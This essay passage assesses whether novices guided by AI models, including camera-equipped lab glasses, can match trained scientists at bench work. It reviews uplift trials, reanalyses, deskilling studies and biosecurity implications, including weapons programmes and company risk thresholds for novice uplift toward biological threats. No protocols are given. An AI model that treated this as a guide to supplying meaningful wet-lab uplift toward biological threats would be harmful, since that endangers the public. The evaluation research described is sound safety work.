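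### When the novice understands but cannot do it

LabOS can reconstruct the movements of a hand and a pipette in three dimensions, so a model might one day time the plunger's rise exactly, but an exact description would not steady the novice's hand. The camera would still show the failure and the model could respond, but from then on the feedback loop is a way for the novice to practise.

Feedback can even make an unsteady hand worse. Suppose a novice aims at the right volume but varies randomly by 4% from tube to tube, which is within the 5% limit. After each tube, the model estimates how far off the volume was and has the novice turn the dial to cancel the error. This would fix a constant error, but when the error is random, each tube has its own error plus the reverse of the last one. The spread grows by a factor of √2, to about 5.7%, so the novice exceeds the limit even though the model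 estimated each error accurately. A good adviser would wait for several tubes before deciding whether to correct anything.

Another option is to have a robot make the movements instead of the novice. The LabOS team has demonstrated a robotic arm that handles repetitive jobs such as mixing. If the arm did the pipetting too, the pair might well meet the standard, but the novice would no longer be doing the handwork, so the result would be evidence about automation.

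### Closer to advice than to shared control

In LabOS, the novice makes every movement by hand, and the model comments every few seconds. When the robotic arm is used, it takes over a whole task and then hands back. The novice and the system therefore never share control the way a learner driver and an instructor with a second brake pedal do, where both can act on the same movement while it is happening. The agent that Skowronek and colleagues built was even further from shared control, since it took just over two minutes on average to produce its notes on a finished recording. In the trial that Hong and colleagues describe, the model saw the bench only when a participant thought to upload a still image.

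These systems demonstrate only advice, though at best they give it often and without being asked. People already get useful work done this way. Surgeons guide distant colleagues by video, and *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes simulated emergencies in which physicians saw through the glasses of ambulance crews and told them what to do. But the crews were trained and could carry out the instructions. There is much less evidence for untrained people, and most of it concerns what models recognise. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), another survey of smart glasses, recommends judging such systems by completion time, rework, quality at the first attempt and the worker's load, not by recognition accuracy alone. Neither LabSuperVision nor ExpVid uses any of these four measures.

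How closely the model and the novice are joined also depends on how long the action takes. Choosing a tube, setting a volume and keeping the steps in order take several seconds or longer, and the results stay in view. The model can therefore influence the novice before a mistake matters, which makes the case for a single system fairly good. Its help also arrives soon enough to meet Clark and Chalmers's condition of easy access. But a single press of the plunger is over before the model can help. Its comments have to come between presses, much as a coach's tend to come between attempts, so the coaching view fits this part of the work best.

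A faster model would only partly close the gap. "Let it up more slowly" takes over a second to say, and the novice needs time to react, so spoken instructions could not guide a half-second movement even if the model replied instantly. A tone or a vibration in the handle might be quick enough. The model would then be helping to guide the movement itself, and the comparison with the second brake pedal would start to fit.

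## Whether novices with models perform like experts

Only results at the bench can settle whether novices with models perform like experts, because a model can recognise a great deal in a video without anyone's experiment succeeding. In the largest published trial, novices who could consult AI models did no better on the main outcome than novices who could not, although the models probably helped a little with individual tasks. The trial tested the pair only indirectly, because the models saw only the photographs that participants chose to upload. It also had no group of trained scientists, so nobody knows how well an expert would have done in the same conditions.

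### Eight weeks in the laboratory

The dye exercise was a warm-up in the trial that Hong and colleagues describe. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half came from biological fields, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The organisers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They blocked AI tools for the internet-only group and stopped everyone from asking other people for help.

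Four harder tasks followed the dye task: keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), getting cells to produce a low-risk virus, and measuring RNA. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the first three. The organisers set the goals but gave no instructions, and participants chose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used a model.

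Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This small gap is no evidence that models made anyone worse and only weak evidence that they made no difference. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

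The separate tasks are more informative because more people succeeded at some of them. Active Site gives these percentages in its own summary of the trial.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Dye exercise | 78 | 82 |
| Cell culture | 55 | 69 |
| Molecular cloning | 18 | 16 |
| Virus production | 12 | 18 |
| RNA measurement | 7 | 10 |

Most people in both groups eventually passed the dye exercise, so a novice with a few weeks, a pipette and the internet can usually meet the standard at least once. Passing once doesn't show that they can meet it reliably, because someone with a one-in-five chance of passing on each attempt would have an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

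Cell culture provides the strongest evidence that the models helped. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, a difference that is statistically significant. However, that comparison excludes people who dropped out, and they may have differed between the two groups.

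Of the 77 people with models, 53 succeeded at cell culture. At the internet group's success rate, about 43 of the 77 would have. Unless the models also caused some people to fail, about 10 of the 53 succeeded because they had a model. The argument for the bearer claim depends on the task being one that neither member of the pair could do alone, but most of the people who succeeded at cell culture could probably have done it without a model.

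Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical analysis, which they added after the low success rates became clear. They estimate that access to an AI model multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of people succeed with the internet alone, about 14% would succeed with a model, with a plausible range of 7% to 26%. Even 26% is far from expert performance, unless trained scientists also fail such a task most of the time.

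The models did seem to help people get further. Staff tracked 22 steps across the harder tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of people completed the step with models than without. The benefit was clearest in getting started, where novices often fail if they have an objective and a stocked laboratory but no instructions.

### What the photographs and videos suggest

About 60% of the people with models uploaded at least one image. Those who uploaded more images or used the models more heavily were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Images may still help, because people may photograph their cells more often when the cells look unhealthy, which would hide any benefit. Novices also have to realise that something needs a second opinion before they photograph it, a problem that continuous video might solve.

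Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people with models became somewhat less confident in them, while the people without models became more convinced that one would have helped. The novices may have lacked demonstrations most, as Hong and colleagues suspect. If so, a model that watches the bench but can only talk would still be less helpful than a good video in one respect, because it can't show the movement.

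The novices did worse than experts had expected. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results, including virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast for the group with models was 27%, about five times the actual figure. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 40% for novices with models and 30% for novices without. Only 17 virologists took part, but their overestimates are what one would expect from Collins's idea of mismatched saliences, since experts tend to forget how much a beginner doesn't know.

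That error is also a reason not to guess how trained scientists would have performed. Besides loosening the standard for the dye exercise, the organisers cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level because of constraints in the experiment. They made this cut after the trial, but before they knew which group had done better. A pass mark that experts consider reasonable on paper may be hard for anyone to reach with the materials and time available.

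### Separating bad advice from bad handwork

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, offer an explanation for much of the failure other than a lack of tacit knowledge, which the low success rates had at first seemed to confirm as the barrier. Their team, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, went back to the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on the part of the cloning task in which participants chose which pieces of DNA to use and how to join them. People make these choices at a computer, so manual skill doesn't affect them.

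Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials for the task and only 12 succeeded. Going by each person's last attempt, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 33 people used the right pieces of DNA and that 29 of those also used the right method. The original analysis had counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, which would mean that 44 had what they needed and then failed at the bench. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, of which only some were right, and then used the wrong ones.

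This changes the estimated success rate for the handwork. Twelve successes is 21% if 56 people reached that stage with a workable plan, but 41% if only 29 did. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked however well they carried it out.

Suppose all 60 had received and followed perfect advice, and 41% of them had then succeeded. About 25 of the 77 would have completed the task instead of 12, doubling the success rate from 16% to 32%, and 35 of the 60 would still have failed at the bench. On these assumptions, advice and handwork were both serious obstacles, and removing only one would have left most people unsuccessful.

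The calculation assumes that the people with bad plans were as able as the people with good ones. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether those with bad plans would have made some other mistake at the bench. They may have been less able, because the mid-2025 models did much worse when people asked poor questions, and someone who writes careful questions may also label tubes carefully. If so, 41% is too high for the group as a whole.

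Counting only the last attempt could also push the figure up. A participant might choose the right DNA, spoil the handwork, conclude that the choice was wrong and switch to other pieces. That manual failure would be counted as a planning failure. The figure could instead be too low, because some of the 17 people who failed with a good plan may have received bad instructions for carrying it out. Even without these problems, a group of 29 is so small that the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 26% to 59%, which would give between 15 and 36 successes instead of the 25.

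The reanalysis also suggests a limit to what a camera can fix. A model that watched the bench might have caught a spill or a missed step, but there would have been no visible mistake to flag when a participant picked up the wrong piece of DNA on the model's recommendation, because the participant would have seemed to be following the plan.

### Errors that novices do not notice

The participants could try repeatedly and get their products checked within a day, but they could still fail to notice that the plan was bad, because a failed check could mean either that the plan was wrong or that they had carried it out badly. Novices have good reason to suspect their own execution, and those who do will repeat a hopeless plan with more care. A trained scientist who has carried out similar work successfully would be more likely to look at the plan again.

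The requests for materials suggest the same weakness. Hong and colleagues found that models led people to send their first requests sooner, but people with models were about as likely as people without them to request the right things. Ordering several pieces of DNA when only some are right also suggests that people did not know which recommendation to believe.

The problem is easier to study in on-screen tasks, because researchers can compare a person using a model with the model alone. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and computing tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but this is an odds ratio, which makes the gain look somewhat larger than it was. Accuracy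 was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with models, or roughly three and a half times as high.

That is still a large improvement, and novices with models beat the experts on three of the four sets of questions for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The comparison slightly favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Still, the results give some support to the claim that novices with models perform like experts on screen-based tasks.

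But the models often did better without the novices. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49%, experts 33%, and novices with models 25%. On a test about human pathogens, novices with models scored 41%, the same as the average model alone and better than the experts' 31%. Novices with models did beat the best model alone on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard questions, by 28% to 21%. However, a few participants had found some of those questions online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early.

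A person improves on a model's answers only if they add more right answers than they lose. If the novices in the molecular biology test never found a right answer that the models would have missed, they must have lost about half of the right answers the models could have given. They could have lost one by rejecting it, by choosing another model's answer, or by asking a question too vague to produce it.

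About 83% of the novices tried to verify the models' output, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models, but their checking was not very effective. When novices with models said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for equally confident novices without models. Using models improved novices' judgement of their own answers, but they were still overconfident.

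Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Making this a rule for the bench would be risky, because deferring helps when the model is right more often than the person, and a novice can't easily judge that. In the cloning task, a participant who deferred to a model with the wrong answer spent days on work that could not succeed.

People who know something about the work seem to be in a better position. *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (Brosch, Langer and colleagues, 2026) tested 673 final-year IT apprentices in Germany, some of them on tasks deliberately chosen from outside their training. Access to AI raised their performance on those tasks by 26 to 31 percentage points. The apprentices had years of training in a neighbouring area, worked entirely on computers, and could often run their work to see whether it did what they wanted. The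 laboratory novices had much less to help them. The gains also tended to be larger among apprentices who knew more about AI, which fits the suggestion that experience with models can partly make up for inexperience in the task.

### A trial that began with live video

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest published experiment to the novice with camera glasses, though its designers changed the design before running it. The ten volunteers were employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, and none had worked in a wet lab. They had to get bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin, which takes about three days.

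While designing the study, the researchers gave volunteers a version of ChatGPT that could take in video and sound and speak its answers. Volunteers generally found it distracting and went back to reading, though the researchers had expected untrained people to find it easier than text. Some disliked the voice, some complained that it interrupted with questions too often, and some had trouble positioning the camera to show their work. The model also repeatedly told people to press a red button that their equipment didn't have.

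These complaints concern an early system with a rough interface, and the researchers still expect video and voice to be essential for a useful laboratory assistant. Glasses would solve the camera placement problem. Interruptions are harder to fix, because speaking without being asked makes the model both useful and annoying. It has to be right often enough to be worth the novice's attention.

A novice can catch the red button error because the button is not there to press. That error caused confusion and delay, but the wrong choice of DNA was more damaging because the novice could carry it out in full. A model's errors are therefore most dangerous to a novice when the instruction can be followed, sounds sensible and fails only later.

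The researchers gave five volunteers internet access and OpenAI's o1, a text-based reasoning model, and gave the other five only internet access. Three of the five volunteers with the model completed the task on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals rose to four with the model and three without, and laboratory tests confirmed the product for three and two of them, respectively. If the model made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large would still occur about a quarter of the time.

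When volunteers got stuck, an expert also offered help, for instance with writing another question for the model, and gave brief guidance before a second attempt. This makes the results hard to use as evidence about the pair, since part of the diagnosis came from a third party who knew the work. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the task was too easy to separate the groups well, though the help may have made it look easier than it was. They recommend studying how people and models interact rather than trying to reach statistical significance. They found the red-button problem by watching the volunteers, and a count of successes would have missed it. But numbers are still needed to show that a pair performs as well as a scientist.

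As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have randomly assigned novices to live video guidance and compared their results with those of trained scientists. Apart from this early version, the closest to such a trial is the pilot testing of the LabOS glasses that Scientific American reported.

### How quickly the results go out of date

All of these bench results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released up to September 2026. Of the effects, 44% had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. Most of the effects that disappeared were mistakes that newer models no longer make. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in the cloning task.

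Novices have not improved as fast as AI models. People who start laboratory work in 2026 may be more used to AI than those who started in 2025, but they are no better at handwork. One can therefore treat the advice in the Active Site trial as out of date and the handwork as roughly current. Four of the 12 people who succeeded at cloning also completed the other two core tasks. If perfect advice on cloning had produced 25 successes, and a third of those people had also completed the other two tasks, about 8 of the 77 would have completed all three, or 11%.

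All the doubts about the 41% also apply to this estimate, which leaves out any improvement in advice on the other tasks. It is still higher than the forecasters expected. After learning the 2025 results, but without the reanalysis, they gave a median forecast of 7% for a repeat of the trial with 2026 models and did not expect 11% until 2030. They may have attributed too much of the failure to the novices' handwork.

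Some unpublished work is more favourable to the models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* mentions internal studies in which novices with a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. In the Active Site trial, heavier use made no detectable difference. The institute doesn't give success rates or participant numbers, so readers can't tell whether the results differ because its tasks were easier, its models were better or its novices were more persistent. Persistent people may also ask more questions and succeed more often without the questions causing their success.

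The institute also tested models on questions that pair a photograph with a request a novice might make, such as how to interpret the reading on an instrument. Models first outperformed experts on these questions in mid-2025. This is good evidence that a novice with a camera can get excellent advice when the question is well chosen. But the institute's researchers chose the photographs and wrote the questions, while at the bench the novice or the model has to realise that there is a question to ask.

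### A comparison that would settle the claim

METR, one of whose researchers helped lead the Active Site trial, points out that such trials measure a model's abilities combined with people's skill at using it. This is a drawback for estimating the most a model could contribute to a dangerous project, but it is the right measurement for the performance claim, which concerns what the novice and model achieve together. However, the trial compared novices using a model only with other novices.

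A proper test needs novices with a model that sees the bench, novices without one, and trained scientists, all with the same materials, time and pass mark. It also needs a stand-in for the model working alone. Since a model can't do the handwork, an experienced technician could carry out its instructions exactly and withhold their own judgement. The technician's handwork is dependable, so failures would mostly come from the model's advice. The results could separate the explanations that the Active Site trial left mixed together.

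| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The pair matches the scientists, and novices without a model do much worse | The performance claim holds for this task, and the model accounts for the difference |
| Novices match the scientists with or without a model | The task is too easy to show what a model adds |
| The pair falls short, but the technician following the model matches the scientists | The advice is good, and the trouble lies in the handwork or in how the novice understands the advice |
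| The pair and the technician both fall short | The advice is a serious obstacle |

The dye exercise would suit a first test because it is safe, cheap and quick to measure. Each person should make many series, and the researchers would have to decide beforehand how close the results must be to count as a match. Failing to find a difference is not enough to establish a match, as the Active Site trial shows, because a small or noisy study can miss a real difference.

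Suppose scientists pass 80% of the time, and the researchers will accept the pair as equivalent if its pass rate is no more than 10 percentage points lower. If the pair is just as good as the scientists, the researchers would need about 250 people in each group, each doing one series, for an 80% chance of confirming equivalence. Having each person repeat the series would reduce the number of people needed, but not proportionally, because a person who is careless in one series is likely to be careless in the next.

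The same test could measure whether novices notice bad advice. If participants consented to occasional errors, the researchers could make the model name the wrong tube in a few series and count how many people object. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a similar method, such as mislabelling samples, to create problems that are hard to diagnose. If trained scientists wearing the same glasses caught most of the planted errors and novices caught few, a novice and the model together would be less dependable than their ordinary results suggest, though the difference would appear only when the model was wrong.

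Researchers would also need to record what happened within each series. *From Seeing to Acting* recommends reporting how many of a system's interventions were correct and how well people recovered from errors. If researchers also recorded whether the novice followed each instruction, they could make the kind of count that Rodriguez and colleagues had to reconstruct from notebooks more than a year after the trial.

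METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, comparable to what developers of leading biology benchmarks have spent, and proposes running such trials about twice a year. It considers the shortage of people who can organise them a bigger problem than the cost.

The novices would need time to get used to the glasses before the test. Everyone in the Active Site trial had four hours of training with AI models, and 40% of the group with models still never uploaded an image. A novice who first works with the model on the day of the test would probably do worse than one who has a settled routine with it. But novices practicing with the glasses would also be practicing with the pipette, so those without a model should spend the same number of hours at the bench before the test.

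## What remains when the model is taken away

A trial that compares novice-model pairs with trained scientists measures what the novice and the model achieve together. To find out where the competence lies, researchers also need to remove the model and have the novice make another series of dilutions alone. The results should fall to roughly the novice's starting level if the model was a working part of a larger system, but much of the improvement should remain if the novice learned from the model.

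Education research distinguishes effects *with* a technology, which amplify what people can do while they use it, from effects *of* a technology, which remain when they work without it (Perkins, 1993). The terms come from *Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991), which held that computers improve intellectual performance most when the user is consciously engaged in the partnership. A novice who asks why a tube was wrong may therefore retain more skill than one who only swaps it.

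### What each view predicts

Testing a novice without the model once is not enough, because the novice can depend on it in the first week and not in the eighth. The invented figures in the table show what researchers might see if they tested the same novice repeatedly, each time with the model and then without it. Each figure is the percentage of dilution series that pass.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 | Week 8 |
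|---|---|---|---|
| The model is a component | 80 with, 10 without | 80 with, 15 without | 80 with, 20 without |
| The model is a coach | 20 with, 10 without | 50 with, 45 without | 80 with, 80 without |
| The pair begins as a system and ends as a trained person | 80 with, 10 without | 80 with, 45 without | 80 with, 80 without |

In the mixed case, the pair's results never change, although by the end the novice has taken over everything the model used to do. The aided series alone would not show this shift.

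Taking the model away does not show whether the pair is competent or the model extends the novice's ability, because an extended ability also fails when the aid is removed. Otto would be lost without his notebook, and Jens, the painter with the colour-identifying glasses, would confuse reds and greens again. Replacing the novice is more informative. If a stranger takes the novice's place and does equally well on the first morning, the first novice contributed little beyond the handwork, and it is hard to credit that novice with an extended ability. If the stranger does much worse, the first novice had learned something about working with the model. That supports the view that the model extends the novice, although a practised team also does worse when it loses a member.

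One poor session without the model is weak evidence that the novice retained nothing, since even a trained scientist might stumble on the first day without a familiar notebook. The researchers again need a comparison group with equal practice. They also have to decide how to treat notes, because a novice who has copied the model's corrections onto a card may not have learned them but no longer needs the model to supply them.

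### Doctors with and without the computer's help

Some of the most relevant evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can analyze the same video and mark anything suspicious on the screen, but the doctor does all the handwork, as the novice does at the bench.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If AI caused the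 fall, the doctors got worse at something they could already do. The table leaves out this possibility.

The cause is uncertain because the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists changes in the mix of patients, seasonal variation and longer trends as other possible explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also urges caution about blaming AI alone in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The centres also kept using the system on other days, so the doctors were switching between working with and without AI rather than losing it entirely.

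In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. Among the seven less experienced doctors, this rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal.

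When Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between the doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase, without the system, were about the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). Without that adjustment, the doctors seem to have kept more than half of the gain, but the three who found polyps most often at the start performed 41% of the group's colonoscopies in the first phase and 71% in the last. The adjustment did not allow for differences between the patients, who were older in the last phase and so more likely to have polyps. The researchers had expected the gain to last. The interval is wide enough to include a modest gain or loss, and three of the seven doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Still, the best estimate is that these doctors noticed more only while the system was on, as one would expect if it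 was a component. The six experienced doctors hardly changed in any phase.

Beginners may keep more skill if they learn with AI from the start. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, all under human supervision. Each then performed 1,000 colonoscopies unaided. The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the others found them in 30.3%. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts during training gave the first group a habit of looking more carefully. With only three doctors in each group, however, one who was unusually good at spotting adenomas could account for much of the difference, even across so many patients.

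All three studies measure noticing, which at the bench means seeing the bubble in the tip. They are less informative about handwork, because even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before they began. The Polish decline is also a poor guide to how a complete novice would fare, because a novice has no skill to lose. The Norwegian result is more relevant, because it suggests that people can work with a system that detects things for them and get no better at noticing things themselves.

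### Copying answers and copying decisions

How much people keep may depend on what the model gives them. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this in mathematics lessons (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the randomised trial involved nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms at a Turkish high school, over four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023.

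KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students who practised with ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than students who practised without it, but scored 17% worse on a later test that they took alone. Another group used a version that gave hints and held back the answers. They solved 127% more practice problems but did about as well on the test as the students who had never had help, so the hints prevented the harm but produced no measurable benefit on the test. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, so a novice's confidence would be a poor substitute for a test taken without the model.

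Bastani and colleagues think that students used the model as a crutch. A student can copy an answer and skip the practice, whereas a novice at the bench still has to fill every tube. In that respect the bench is a better place to learn with a model than the classroom. But the novice can copy the model's decisions about which tube comes next, whether a tip is good and when to start again. The novice could therefore get better at the handwork while depending on the model for judgement. That gap would be serious, since many participants in the Active Site trial failed at cloning because of a bad plan, and better handwork would not have helped them.

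### Skills that stay in the hands

A few experiments have tested manual skills directly. In *WeldAR*, Xu, Purnamasari and colleagues (2026) put a headset inside a welding helmet. The headset tracks the torch and shows wearers, as they weld, whether its speed, distance and two angles are within range. Twenty-four people with no welding training learned with the headset and with instructional videos, half starting with the headset and half with the videos. After each kind of training, they welded six lines without feedback.

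On the first of these tests, people who had trained with the headset stayed closer to the targets than people who had watched the videos (P = 0.032). They did better mainly on the torch's speed and its angle to the metal, and the headset made no detectable difference to its distance. The headset group did just as well after moving on to the videos. The paper also describes a marked drop in performance when the headset's support ended for the group that started with the videos, but that group took its video test before it had used the headset, so its poor result was a low starting point and isn't evidence that people lose the skill.

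A machine can therefore help a novice learn a physical skill, provided the novice is practising and the feedback comes quickly enough to affect a movement in progress. Spoken advice about a pipette's plunger is too slow for that. However, the welding test came only minutes after the training, and instructors already knew which four quantities to measure.

Bellos, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents*, tested a setup closer to the novice's glasses: a headset with a camera and an AI agent that follows the wearer's progress and gives instructions. Twelve people made tea, sandwiches and a dessert quesadilla, and applied a tourniquet. They did each task once with the agent, once with paper instructions and once with only a brief description of the goal. On first attempts, they succeeded 70% of the time with the agent, 29% with paper and 20% with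 only the description. People who had started with the agent then succeeded unaided 67% of the time, compared with 50% for those who had started with paper.

Almost all of the agent's benefit seems to have remained, which fits the mixed case well. But each figure comes from only a few attempts, and nobody did a task unaided twice in a row, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from repetition. These tasks also depend largely on knowing the steps, which are easy to put into words and fairly easy to remember soon afterwards.

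Other studies of beginners suggest the same. In *Exploring Accelerated Skill Acquisition via Tandem Training for Colonoscopy* (2025), novices who had an expert's direct help during simulated procedures improved their times by an average of 53.4% between their first and last unassisted attempts, compared with 6.2% for novices without that help. That help came from a human, but *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* pools three randomised trials with 281 medical students and finds no significant difference in technical performance between automated coaching and human instruction. In *Technology-enhanced training in basic robotic surgical skills*, 30 novices received visual feedback on their movements. The group that was shown its speed improved most and was still faster two weeks later.

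Two weeks is a long follow-up in this field. None of the 11 studies in *Augmented Reality in Surgical Training* reported whether people retained their skills, and only 4 of the 30 in *Augmented Reality–Enhanced Simulation in Surgical Education* did. Hong and colleagues measured what people achieved over eight weeks with models available, not what they could do without them. *From Seeing to Acting* recommends that studies of smart glasses test separately whether people can finish the task, remember it later, do a new version of it and work without the glasses.

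The design of the aid may matter as much as the length of the training. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) proposes assistance that steers learners towards the situations they can learn most from. A student racing driver who always stays on the ideal line may corner cleanly but struggle to recover after drifting wide. Similarly, a model that prevents every bubble gives the novice no practice dealing with them.

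A novice who lost the model would probably remember the order of the steps and the pipette settings, at least for a while, and keep some of the handwork. The novice seems less likely to keep the ability to recognise a fault that nobody points out, and may never have learned to choose a plan if the model always chose it.

### What withdrawing access can cut off

These differences matter for biological risk because a government or company that withdraws a model removes only the competence that still depends on it. In the mixed case in the table, withdrawing the model in the first week would cut the success rate from 80% to 10%. Withdrawing it in the fourth week would cut the rate to 45%, and withdrawing it in the eighth would have no effect.

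On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The models were available again on July 1. Unless they had already learned to work alone, a novice using one of these models would have lost 19 days of work, or less if another company's model was good enough.

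Withdrawal fails in a different way when people can download a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because nobody can take back a copy that someone already has. A novice paired with such a copy is about as hard to stop as a trained person, and in some ways harder. The copy doesn't fade the way manual skill does without practice, and its owner can give it to any number of other novices.

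### What weapons programmes had besides skilled hands

The historical evidence that skill is a barrier concerns teams more than individuals. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation, interviewed former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan between 2008 and 2012. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), she argues that expertise and the conditions in which people used it limited past programmes more than access to materials and equipment did. Much of the knowledge was spread across a team, and no member had all of it.

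Money and time did not guarantee success. The Soviet programme lasted about 60 years and cost an estimated $35 billion but, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, achieved less than that investment might suggest. The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo spent about $10 million over six years and failed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes much of the difference between programmes to management and organisation, including how freely specialists could work together. Secrecy made collaboration harder because a covert programme has to limit who knows what.

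One can argue from this history that a novice and a model together may qualify as an expert. If no single weapons scientist ever had the whole competence, it is unfair to reject the pair because neither member has it. A model also has some knowledge of many disciplines, so a novice can ask it questions that a programme would have sent to several specialists, without the barriers that secrecy puts between departments. Jefferson and colleagues note that student teams in iGEM, an annual synthetic biology competition, still need guided instruction and collective expertise. A model can supply at least some of the guidance.

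But a competence that some groups have is not one that every group has. Iraq's small programme involved about 100 people, and the Soviet programme may have involved thousands. These people had done practical work themselves and could notice one another's mistakes. Jefferson and colleagues describe collective tacit knowledge as something experts from different disciplines develop by working together, and it includes things nobody wrote down. A model cannot have learned those from the scientific literature, and a novice has never worked in such a team.

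The second argument is stronger for anything as large as a weapons programme. The first shows only that a pair can in principle have a competence, and the programmes' failures suggest that even experienced teams often lacked the one they needed. The history is only a partial guide, though, because none of those teams had a model to consult. It also provides little evidence about groups between the two extremes, such as several people who each have a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, points out that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to bridge gaps in their knowledge. They would already have practical skill and some judgement, so they would need less from the model.

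If a programme's competence depends on its members working together, dispersing them can destroy that competence even though each member keeps their own skills. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recommends that policies target knowledge and the conditions for using it, as well as materials. Withdrawing a model from a novice who depends on it would work in the same way as dispersing a team.

### Why risk thresholds measure uplift

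AI companies' safety frameworks focus on how much a model helps people, which avoids most of these questions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its "High" threshold for biology at meaningful help to novices in creating known threats. It counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, which would include many people who have spent some time in a laboratory.

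Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial, run before Beam's release, in which novices planned a hypothetical biological threat with the help of either an early version of Beam or Kimi K3, another developer's model. Assessors checked the plans for 14 features. Fewer people scored above zero with Beam than with Kimi K3, and the highest score in the Beam group was lower. Reflection acknowledges that the trial did not capture tacit knowledge, laboratory skill or troubleshooting, because nobody tested the plans at the bench. It has begun wet-lab trials for more capable models.

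The risk a model adds depends on what it is compared with. Suppose 5% of novices succeed at a task with the internet alone, 20% with an existing model and 18% with a new one. The new model adds no risk if everyone can already use the existing one, but it still more than triples the success rate compared with the internet alone. A company that compares its model only with a rival's can therefore report no added risk even when both models help novices a great deal.

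None of these measurements depends on whether the competence belongs to the pair, or on whether the pair is a contributory expert. At most they depend on the performance claim, and often on less. For example, if novices' success rate rose from 2% to 10%, that fivefold uplift could be a serious concern even if trained scientists succeeded 60% of the time.

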